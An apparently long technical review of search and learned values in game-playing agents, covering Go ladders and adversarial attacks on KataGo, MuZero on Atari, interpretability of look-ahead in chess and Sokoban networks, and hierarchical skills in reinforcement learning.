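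The ladder is the classic example of a Go position that is very hard to judge in a single pass. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A ladder starts when a group has only one such point left. The defender extends into that point, which gives the group two empty points, and the attacker fills one of them. These moves repeat in a diagonal zigzag across the board. If the ladder reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole group. If it runs into one of the defender's stones, the group connects to that stone and escapes, leaving the attacker with a trail of weak stones. A ladder that crosses most of the board takes more than fifty moves.

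In a ladder, two positions that differ by a single stone on the far side of the board can have opposite values. Reading ahead takes little computation because nearly every move is forced, and human players trace the diagonal by eye. An exact value would already include the outcome, but a learned value is a guess based on similar positions, and the most similar position may have the opposite result. To evaluate ladders correctly without search, a network has to learn a computation that replaces fifty moves of reading.

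Networks can learn to read ladders, but slowly. AlphaGo Zero's network received only the positions of the stones, and Silver and colleagues were surprised that it learned ladders much later in training than other concepts, although ladders are among the first things human players learn. KataGo's input includes a hand-made feature that marks stones a ladder could capture. Computing that feature requires reading out the ladder, so even when KataGo's policy is used without search, it relies on the results of a small one.

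### Attacks on strong Go programs

Ladders come up often enough in self-play for training to cover them eventually. To find positions that training had missed, Wang and colleagues built an adversary, a second program trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions, then stronger ones, then ones that searched more. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

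The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. When KataGo searched with eight simulations per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%.

Wang and colleagues then blocked the passing trick and trained again. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than humans. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million simulations per move, and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned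 the strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its winning chances at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. This error also explains why search helped so little. A tree search evaluates the positions at the ends of its lines with the same value network. If that network misjudges every position with a ring in it, looking ten moves further gives the same wrong answer, and Go has no discount factor to shrink the error with depth. Only a line that reaches the capture reveals the mistake, and the search rarely explores such lines because the policy network gives the key moves low probability.

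### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped working and won none of 50 games against a later network with 32 simulations per move. But after more training against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training adversaries to beat each defended program. The first defence was more than twice as much of this extra training for KataGo networks. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary found an attack and KataGo trained against it. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, an architecture that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They tried it because one theory blamed the ring problem on the local processing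 in KataGo's convolutional network.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
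| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table use rings. Another adversary instead gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a board position stops it from recapturing. That attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, but did less well against deeper search. Against the network that had gone through nine rounds, one ring attack won 81% of games at 512 simulations and only 4% at 4,096. More search therefore helps much more against some attacks than others.

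After nine rounds, the final network beat all the earlier adversaries but lost to a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues report that people find the variations subtle and about equally easy to defend against, but the networks did not generalize smoothly from one to the next. Finding new attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computation as training the defence. The transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional design does not cause the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely has to defend a ring, because its opponent has not learned to attack one either.

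Large value errors normally do little harm in states that rarely come up, but an opponent who picks the position can choose the states where the values are worst. The same concern applies to networks people use today. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page warns that a small network from September 2025, apparently optimized for play against superhuman opponents, may be fragile and play poor moves when behind or in unfamiliar situations.

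### Why search added so little in Atari

MuZero also learned 57 Atari video games, with 50 simulations per search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the search budget of the trained program, its average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and declined slightly after that. The program already did well with a single simulation, which means playing straight from the policy network. R2D2, an earlier program that learned action values and used no search, reached a median of 1,921% of the human score, compared with 2,041% for MuZero.

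Game length doesn't explain why search helped more in Go than in Atari. An Atari game in these tests could last 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames, and MuZero chose an action every fourth frame, so a game took up to 27,000 decisions. A Go game takes a few hundred. If length made search necessary, search should have helped more in Atari.

Search did matter in Atari during training. On Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training targets with ordinary Q-learning and removed the search. The network learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They suggest that by the end of training MuZero's raw policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". The network also learned from search in Go, but the supplement to the journal version, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, shows that searching again at decision time still gave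 a large benefit throughout training.

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate in Atari, which would make deep searches less useful. They also point out that Atari has at most 18 actions, compared with up to 361 points on a Go board. They conclude in the supplement that models help most in "precision planning domains". These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't separate them. Some of the flatness may also come from the scoring. MuZero got the maximum score of 21 in all 1,000 test games of Pong, so search couldn't improve it, whereas a Go rating has no maximum.

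Together with the chess results, the Go and Atari evidence points to a few properties that predict how much search will add.

Some long sequences in Go have to be exact, such as a fifty-move ladder, which fails if one move is wrong. Suppose a game contains 30 positions with only one winning move, and a network finds that move 97% of the time. It finds all 30 in 40% of games. If search raises the rate to 99.5%, it finds all 30 in 86% of games. In most Atari games, by contrast, a wrong joystick move is held for a fifteenth of a second and is usually easy to correct with the next one.

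Search helps little when the best actions have nearly equal true values (a small action gap), as they do at many moments in an Atari game because the agent acts so often. It helps most in positions like those in Go where two moves look equally good to the network but one wins and the other loses. The gain from search therefore depends on how often the network misjudges moves whose true values are far apart, and counting the moves it rates as close isn't enough to predict that gain.

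In a game without an opponent, an agent that learns from its own play mostly meets the states it trained on. An opponent can steer the game into unfamiliar states. Search helps if it can reach a position that the network evaluates correctly, as it can against the passing trick. It helps much less if the network misjudges the whole region of positions, as it does with the rings.

Search depends on an accurate model and a reward within reach. It can't find a reward that neither the model nor the value network has learned to predict. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, MuZero scored 0 with search, R2D2 scored about 2,061 without it, and human testers scored about 4,753.

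The size of a game's tree is a poor predictor of whether a program can play it well without search. Tseng and colleagues cite DeepNash, a DeepMind program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. Stratego's game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's, yet DeepNash learned to play it well without search. Its training method is designed to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest that such methods might find weaknesses like the rings and remove them during training.

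## Whether networks that play without search look ahead internally

A chess or Go network that picks its move in one pass may still run a search within that pass, in which case training has moved the search inside the network instead of replacing it. The moves look the same either way, so researchers have examined the network's internal computation.

A network that plays without search may choose its moves in one of three main ways. It may only do *pattern recognition*, reacting to features of the current position, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, without representing any later move. It may have a *fixed shallow look-ahead*, with circuits that compute a few later moves in the kinds of position it trained on. Or it may run a *general search*, a procedure that compares plans against a goal and would work just as well if the goal changed.

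### Looking inside a network

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact, such as the move the player will make after its next one, from the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass along. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the fact or enough information to work it out. To check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights. Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

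*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, then repeat the first run with one activation swapped in from the second. If the right move becomes much less likely, the network needed information in the original activation. Patching doesn't show what that information represents. It can also miss information that the network keeps in several places, because the untouched copies make up for the swapped one. *Ablation* is a cruder version in which researchers set the activation to zero.

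*Circuit tracing* replaces the network's layers with approximations made of many units, few of which are active at once. People can often describe a unit in words, such as "squares that an enemy rook defends". Researchers then turn units up or down and follow the effects through to the move. This method comes closest to a step-by-step explanation, but the explanation depends on how well the approximation matches the original, and a person has to interpret the units.

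### Future moves in Leela's network

Leela's transformer treats each square as a unit, so researchers can check what it stores on a square where a piece will land later. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using a 109-million-parameter version that chose its moves in one pass. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept only the roughly 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker Leela network did not. The results therefore describe difficult tactics, and the network may handle ordinary positions differently.

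In one of the puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives mate on h4. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 while it is choosing the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board that altered the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak network's, and then patched one square at a time. Patching the landing square of the follow-up move (h4 here) in a layer about two-thirds of the way through cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares that were neither part of the change nor the landing square of either move cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

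They then found that one attention head in a late layer often copied information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. Zeroing the one number that controls this transfer cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 such numbers. Other heads copy information between squares according to how particular pieces move. When the team stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the follow-up square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. A probe predicted the follow-up move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a random network.

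A memorized pattern, such as "knight sacrifice on g6, rook mate on h4", could also explain the involvement of h4. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the attention head that carries information back responds most strongly when the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, which usually means a capture. The head responds weakly when the player's follow-up lands on the square of the opponent's reply. The same rule seems to hold whether the sequence begins with the first move or later in the line. This rule is more general than a stock of memorized combinations but narrower than a full search, which would follow a line whether or not its moves shared squares.

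Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves. The probe was less accurate for later moves, and for the fourth, seven half-moves into the line, it was only somewhat more accurate than on a random network. He concludes that this is near the limit of the network's look-ahead, and that his methods can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Search involves comparing lines of play, so looking ahead along a single line is not yet search. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares lines. Cruz did, on 609 puzzles, using positions where the network was split about evenly between two good moves. Disturbing the follow-up square of one line often made the other line's first move more likely, as expected if the network compares the two lines.

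Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar structure by tracing circuits in BT4, a larger Leela network. They compared the 100 units that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, and by under 2% in positions where the network clearly preferred one move. So the network appears to assess candidate moves in parallel, through mostly separate units.

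Lin and colleagues also tested BT4 without search on forced-mate puzzles, using 20,000 for each length up to four moves and 5,000 for mates in five.

| Moves to mate | Solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% |

The last figure depends on the choice of puzzles and the scoring. The same network solved only 58.0% of the mates in five that Miłosz and colleagues used. Both sets of results decline gradually as the mates get longer. A program that examined every line to a fixed depth would solve every mate within that depth and fail abruptly beyond it. It would also never miss a mate in one, whereas BT4 misses about one in 250, so BT4 doesn't check every move, even one move deep.

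### Winning moves that the last layers discard

Some of these misses happen after the network has found the right move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network that Jenner and colleagues had used. They applied its output stage to the activations of each layer to find the move the network would play if it stopped there. In a tournament between these truncated versions, the one that stopped after 12 of the 15 layers rated 1,117 and the complete network rated 2,268. The last three layers add about half of the rating, but they also discard some correct solutions.

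Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output ranked a different move first. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68%. The team repeated the earlier tests to see whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, and found that the network still represented the winning line. The follow-up move's square still mattered, the same attention head still carried information back, and a probe could still read the follow-up move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

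Wrong training targets don't explain these errors. Leela's usual training search put 93% of its visits on the winning move when run on the puzzles, so the network would have learned the right answer if such positions had come up in training. The network's value estimates also favored the position after the winning move over the one after its chosen move in 97% of cases. That fits the earlier tournament results, where value players beat policy players.

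Sandmann and colleagues attribute the discarded solutions to a learned preference for safe play, which works well in most games. They tested this by *steering*, or adding a fixed vector to the activations. Adding a vector that reduced the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats just before the last layer recovered 71.7% of the discarded solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that the network had solved before.

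However, puzzles reward aggressive moves, so a push towards aggression should help on them whatever caused the original mistake. The steered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. The experiment supports the idea of a bias towards safety, but 71.7% probably overstates the share of mistakes that came from overriding a completed look-ahead. A better puzzle score also does not necessarily mean stronger play, as the network trained on puzzle solutions showed.

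Lin and colleagues traced one such mistake in BT4. White could give mate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. They found units that represented the two facts the mate depends on: White's bishop on d3 covers h7, and Black's rook doesn't defend it. When they edited the activations so that h7 looked defended by the rook, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%. Removing White's own pawn from g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised it to 91.7%, and silencing the unit that detected this pawn had almost the same effect. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defense. The analysis covers one position and doesn't show how often the same thing happens.

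### Plans inside Sokoban agents

A chess network has the same number of layers for every position, so it can't spend longer on a hard one, but an agent with a memory that persists between steps can. Researchers have studied such agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes around walls onto target squares. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a recurrent network that runs several rounds of computation before each action. The network has no world model or search program, but it did well at Sokoban and solved more levels when it had extra computation before acting. This behavior looks like planning, but it could also come from complicated learned heuristics.

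Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the activations of an agent of this kind, trained for 250 million steps. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. The agent played on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes, and its activations have the same layout as the board. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. The probes were tiny and were given only one square's activations, but they did far better than probes given the board itself. When the predicted directions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

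To test whether the agent uses these routes, the team built 200 levels with a short way and a long way to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. The agent normally takes the short way. The team then edited its activations, using the directions the probes had learned, to mark the short way as unused and the first step of the long way as planned. Depending on the layer edited, the agent solved the level by the long way in 90% to 99% of cases when the edits changed its own route, and in 56% to 81% when they changed a box's route. Edits of the same size in random directions worked about 30% of the time for the agent's route and between 4% and 32% for the box's.

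The arrows also show planned routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and the agent sometimes abandoning a blocked route for a longer one. Bush and colleagues compare this to *bidirectional search*, which works from both ends of a problem at once. This evidence consists of examples, so it is less conclusive than the edits.

The agent's plan improves when it has more time to compute. The team made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the plan that the probes read from the network came steadily closer to what the agent went on to do. The team also tested versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Versions whose plans the probes could read more accurately solved more additional levels when given the five idle steps.

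*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) followed a similar agent through training and measured how much eight idle steps improved its performance. The benefit appeared within 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. The agent probably learned to solve medium levels without the extra time but still needed it to solve hard ones. If so, training gradually replaced computation at decision time on the medium levels.

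### Which explanation fits

Pattern recognition alone doesn't account for these results, at least in Sokoban and on hard chess tactics, where disturbing a network's information about later moves changes the move it makes now.

For chess, the evidence best supports a fixed, shallow look-ahead combined with many heuristics. The look-ahead fades after about seven half-moves and depends on the type of position. It is weaker than the internal tree search that Hubinger and colleagues expected, since it covers only a few promising lines and the last layers can override it.

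Leela's network has fifteen layers and looks about seven half-moves ahead, but the number of layers doesn't seem to be what limits it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in a graph, so each added layer roughly doubles the distance. That gives 33 steps for eight layers and 4,097 for fifteen. Chess is much harder than following links in a graph, because the network also has to judge positions and allow for an opponent, and because its training rewards good moves whether or not they come from deep look-ahead.

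The Sokoban agent comes closer to a general search. It can use more time, and Bush and colleagues show examples of it forming plans on levels unlike those it trained on, with extra boxes and targets or with walls that appear and disappear. They also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a network without recurrence. But the design may favor such tasks, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. The design clearly beat more conventional recurrent networks in only two of the five Atari games that Guez and colleagues chose for their planning flavor. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

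Even for the Sokoban agent, experiments have not shown that its search would serve a new objective. The positions of the targets are part of its input, so it can plan towards a target in a new place, but it learned the rule that boxes belong on targets in training. The edits changed the agent's route but not that rule. Steering the chess network came closer to changing an objective, because it altered how much weight the network gave to safety, but the look-ahead still served the same end. A direct test would find where the agent represents its goal, edit it so that, for example, boxes should end up in a corner, and check whether the agent then plans routes to the corner without further training. The result would help show whether a network of this kind has an inner objective in the sense of mesa-optimization.

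## How learned skills shorten a long task

The Sokoban agent plans its route one square at a time, on a board eight squares wide. A plan for crossing a building in single motor commands would have thousands of steps, whether an agent searched for it at decision time or relied on learned values. Skills make each step larger, so the plan needs fewer steps.

### The three parts of an option

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave skills a formal definition that researchers still use widely. They call a skill an *option*, and it has three parts:

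- The *initiation set*, I, contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The option's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs.
- The *termination condition*, β, gives the probability that the option stops in each state it reaches.

"Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs" gives the example of an option, or skill, for opening a door. The agent can start the option only where there is a door. The policy then reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. Because the policy doesn't have to work in other situations, it can be much simpler than a policy for the whole task. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between skills and single actions from the same list.

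The Bellman equation carries over to options with one change:

Q\*(s,o) = E[ r + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q\*(s′,o′) ]

Here s is the state in which the agent starts option o, k is the number of steps the option runs, s′ is the state in which it stops, and r is the sum of the rewards along the way, each discounted back to s. The term maxₒ′ takes the highest value among the options o′ available at s′, and E averages over all random outcomes, including k. Q\* is now the most the agent can earn with the options it has, which may be less than the most that any behaviour can earn. If every option lasts one step, this is the ordinary equation for action values.

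Q-learning changes in the same way. When an option stops, the agent moves Q(s,o) part of the way towards r + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(s′,o′). This update treats the option as one long action.

### A corridor of 1,000 steps

Suppose a corridor is 1,000 steps long and the only reward is at the far end. With one-step learning, information about the reward has to pass through 1,000 backups to reach the start, and the agent makes 1,000 choices on the way. With skills that each walk 20 steps, there are 50 backups and 50 choices. If each backup adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the value at the start is off by 0.05 with skills and by 1.0 without them.

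Skills also make it easier to find the reward in the first place. An agent that steps forwards or backwards at random takes about a million steps to reach the far end, 1,000 steps away, because the time grows with the square of the distance. If it instead picks at random between a skill that walks 20 steps forwards and one that walks 20 steps back, the end is 50 moves away, and reaching it takes about 2,500 moves, or 50,000 steps.

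However, skills do not change how much a distant reward is worth. The exponent k counts single steps, so discounting shrinks the reward at the end of the corridor equally with or without skills.

Sutton and colleagues tested multi-step skills, which they called options, on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where each move goes in the wrong direction a third of the time. They gave the agent two ready-made options per room, one leading to each hallway. When the goal was in a hallway, value iteration over these options found the best policy for every state in two sweeps. With single steps, two sweeps spread values only two cells from the goal.

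### Where skills come from

The hallway options worked because the designers knew the map. An agent without such help has to discover its own skills. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many methods for doing this and groups them by whether they draw on the agent's own experience, recorded data, or large pretrained models such as language models. Most methods first pick an objective for each skill and then train a policy to achieve it.

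One old idea is to look for bottlenecks, such as a doorway that every route between two rooms passes through. A method from 2001 finds states that are common in successful attempts and rare in failed ones. Other methods build a graph of which states lead to which, and look for the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal would separate the start from the goal. The program then rewards a new option for reaching the bottleneck. This suits tasks with doors and keys, but the program needs some experience beyond a door before it can identify that door as a bottleneck.

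The *option-critic*, which Bacon and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains the options and the policy that chooses among them to maximize the task's reward, without using subgoals. This objective doesn't favour long skills. As Klissarov and colleagues point out, single actions can always express an optimal policy, so a learner can score just as well with options that stop after one step.

Another approach is to train one network that takes a subgoal as an extra input. Each subgoal then defines a different skill, and the network can generalize from practised subgoals to nearby ones. Language models can also supply objectives, for instance by writing the code for a reward function.

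### Blocks of actions

The simplest learned skill is a fixed-length block of actions that the agent chooses all at once and carries out without observing its surroundings in between. Roboticists call this *action chunking*, and it first became popular for training robots to imitate recorded demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) applies it to Q-learning. The value network receives a state and a block of h actions, and estimates the total reward for carrying out the whole block and continuing from there. A second network, trained to imitate the recorded data, generates several blocks, and the agent carries out the one with the highest estimate.

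Q-chunking's backup covers h steps, as an n-step return does, but mistakes in the recorded data do less harm. If four clumsy movements follow a good first one, Q-chunking assigns the poor result to the whole block instead of to the first movement, so the agent can still value a different block with the same start separately.

Li and colleagues tested this on 25 simulated robot-arm tasks that give a reward only for success. They trained the agent for a million steps on recorded data, then for another million in which it could also act. The table gives success rates in percent for otherwise similar methods, with blocks of five actions in the last column.

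| Tasks | One-step values | n-step values | Q-chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25, after recorded data only | 51 | 25 | 52 |
| All 25, after acting as well | 63 | 50 | 86 |
| Moving three cubes, after acting as well | 23 | 0 | 64 |
| Moving four cubes, after acting as well | 12 | 0 | 73 |

Imitating the data seems to matter as much as using blocks of movements. When Li and colleagues added blocks to a method that did not imitate, its success on the three-cube tasks fell from 41% to 11%. *SEAR* (2026) also reports unsatisfying results from just adding blocks to a policy. A random block of five movements is no more useful than five random movements, but an imitated block resembles something a competent robot or person once did.

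The block values can still be wrong when the recorded actions were reactions to events. Suppose a ball rolls left or right at random after the robot's first movement, and the person in the recordings always follows the ball and catches it. Every recorded block ends in a catch, whether it reaches left or right, so the network values both kinds at 1. A robot that commits to either one before the ball moves will catch it only half the time. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) analyses this bias and works out when blocks are still better than n-step returns. Its method uses separate block lengths for the value network and the policy.

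### Why distant subgoals are easier to rank

Even an agent that takes single steps can benefit from choosing a subgoal first. Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, explain this with an agent that moves along a line and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. The true value of a state is therefore minus its distance from the goal. They assume that each learned estimate has a random error proportional to the true value, because estimates for distant goals are noisier.

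Suppose an agent's value estimates are typically off by 1% and its goal is 1,000 steps to the right. To choose a step, the agent compares a state worth −999 with one worth −1,001. The difference is 2 and each estimate is typically off by 10, so the agent steps the wrong way 44% of the time. If it instead chooses between subgoals 20 steps to either side, it compares −980 with −1,020. The difference is 40 and the errors are still about 10, so it picks the wrong subgoal about 0.2% of the time. To reach the subgoal, the agent compares states 19 and 21 steps from the subgoal, where errors are about 0.2, so it almost never steps the wrong way.

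In general, if the goal is T steps away and the typical error is a fraction σ of the value, the agent without subgoals errs with probability

Φ( −√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below x. With subgoals k steps away, the probability is at most

Φ( −√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1)) ) + Φ( −√2 / (σ√(k² + 1)) )

The first term is the risk of a wrong subgoal and the second is the risk of a wrong step towards it. A subgoal therefore widens the action gap relative to the noise, much as holding a push for ten time steps does, but the agent can still choose a new subgoal at every step, so it can still react. With errors of 10% at the same distance, however, the agent without subgoals is wrong 49% of the time, and even the best choice of k lowers the bound only to 47%.

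HIQL learns a single *goal-conditioned value function* from recordings. This function takes the goal as an input and estimates how good a state is for reaching it. HIQL uses these values to train two policies, one that proposes subgoals and one that chooses movements. Park and colleagues compared HIQL with a similar method without subgoals, a two-level method whose subgoal is only the next state, and two methods that plan using a learned model. The table gives success rates in percent for a simulated four-legged robot in mazes of increasing size.

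| Maze | No subgoals | Next state as subgoal | HIQL | Trajectory Transformer (plans) | TAP (plans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 64 | 75 | 87 | 100 | 85 |
| Large | 51 | 49 | 88 | 60 | 82 |
| Ultra | 22 | 30 | 53 | 33 | 26 |

In the two bigger mazes, using a second network helped little or not at all when the subgoal was nearby, so the gain seems to come mainly from setting a distant subgoal. The best planner beat HIQL in the medium maze, but HIQL beat both planners in the larger ones, where a planner's model errors can build up over more steps. However, Park and colleagues took the planners' scores from an earlier paper, and HIQL's results varied widely between training runs in the largest maze.

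A separate test on image-based mazes supports the explanation. The values became noisier with distance from the goal. When the goal was at least 50 steps away in a maze the agents had not trained on, HIQL chose the correct action 60% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the method without subgoals.

The formula assumes that errors at different states are independent, which Park and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for a smooth network. With such a network, neighbouring states tend to share an error, which cancels when the agent compares them, so an agent without subgoals should do better than the formula predicts. HIQL's value learning also assumes a deterministic environment. If outcomes depend partly on chance, it treats lucky ones as if the agent could bring them about at will.

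HIQL still learns its values through one-step backups, so its subgoals make the choices easier but don't shorten the chain of estimates. Later methods also shorten the chain. SHARSA, for example, combines subgoals with n-step backups.

### How much of the gain is exploration

In the Q-chunking results, blocks of actions made almost no difference until the agent began to act. Li and colleagues found that in its early movements, the robot arm paused less and reached more varied positions with blocks. Faster backups may also have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

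*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) tests learned skills in NetHack, a dungeon game in which a successful human run takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns. An upper policy sets weights on five simple rewards, such as revealing new parts of the map, eating, or going back up a level, and decides how long to keep those weights, from 1 to 128 steps. A lower policy learns to maximize whatever mixture it receives. After about 5 billion training steps, this agent overtook the agents it was compared with, including an ordinary one without skills, and it stayed ahead until training ended at 40 billion.

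Changing the upper policy's discount factor made little difference, although the factor should need to be close to 1 if the advantage came from looking further ahead. With a factor near 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps, the skill-based agent still beat an ordinary agent with a factor of 0.9995, a horizon of about 2,000 steps. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the gain probably came from better exploration. They call the experiment limited, and it does not rule out a benefit from long horizons, because the lower policy kept a factor of 0.999 throughout. Still, the result means that a skill-based agent's success on a long task is weak evidence that it reasons over the whole task.

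### What skills cost

An agent that commits to a block of actions can't react until the block ends. On the three-cube tasks, Li and colleagues found that performance improved as blocks lengthened to 10 actions. With blocks of 25, the agent learned faster at first but finished with lower performance, and with blocks of 50 it never succeeded. They suspect that long blocks either make the robot too slow to react or are too hard for the network to predict.

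Sutton and colleagues offer a remedy for options in general. At every step, the agent compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is worth more. They prove that, with correct values, this does at least as well as always finishing each option. Noise in the values can cause mistaken switches. The agent also has to make a comparison at every step again, although the values it compares still come from the shorter chain of backups.

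Skills can also stop in the wrong place. If the reward in the corridor is at step 990, an agent with only 20-step skills can stop at 980 or 1,000 but never at 990. Sutton and colleagues had the same problem when they moved the goal to the middle of a room. With only hallway options, the agent could find the goal only by chance while passing through. Adding single steps to the agent's choices fixed this, and value iteration then came close to the correct values everywhere by the fourth sweep. In the corridor, the agent would need 49 skills and 10 single steps, or 59 choices. However, adding single steps gives the agent more to evaluate and explore in each state.

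A subtler problem is a skill set that lacks a behaviour the task requires. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a skill for opening doors that meets a stuck door, which needs an unusual push and jiggle. Matthews and colleagues use a theorem by Fruit and Lazaric to state the cost:

total loss = loss while learning to choose among the skills + T × (best reward per step with single actions − best reward per step with the skills)

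where T is the number of steps taken. Skills usually shrink the first term, because the agent has fewer choices to learn. The second term grows for as long as the agent keeps acting. If the best use of the skills earns 0.01 less per step, the agent loses 10,000 over a million steps even after it has learned to use them perfectly.

Adding skills can make performance worse. Matthews and colleagues found this when they gave more rewards to an older NetHack method whose upper policy can pick only one reward at a time. Their own method improved with more rewards because it could mix rewards.

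Discovering skills remains hard. If the skills are still changing while the upper policy learns to choose among them, the value of each choice keeps shifting. Freezing the skills avoids this, but the agent then can't repair a bad one. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovery can take more data and computation than solving the task directly without skills. If discovery takes 10 million steps and saves 1 million on each later task, it saves as many steps as it used only after ten tasks, and only if the skills suit all of them. The length of a skill is also usually a guess. Q-chunking and its decoupled successor both use the same block lengths in every state, and both papers leave adjustable lengths to future work.

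## Whether skills remove the search or only shorten it

An agent with skills still has to choose which skill to run next. It can search through sequences of skills or compare stored values. Skills save far more work in the search than in the comparison.

### Counting the choices

Suppose a task lasts 40 steps and offers four actions at each step. An agent with eight skills, each ten steps long, makes only four decisions.

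| Method | Amount of work | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Search over single actions | 4⁴⁰, about 10²⁴ sequences | An accurate one-step model, and a search that examines every sequence separately |
| Search over skills | 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences | An accurate model of where each skill ends, and skills that solve the task in some order |
| Greedy choice of actions | 4 × 40 = 160 evaluations | Action values that rank the actions correctly |
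| Greedy choice of skills | 8 × 4 = 32 evaluations | Skill values that rank the skills correctly, and skills that solve the task in some order |

Skills reduce the number of sequences by a factor of about 10²⁰ but the greedy agent's work by a factor of only five. An agent with skills but no learned value function still has to search, although a computer can easily check 4,096 sequences.

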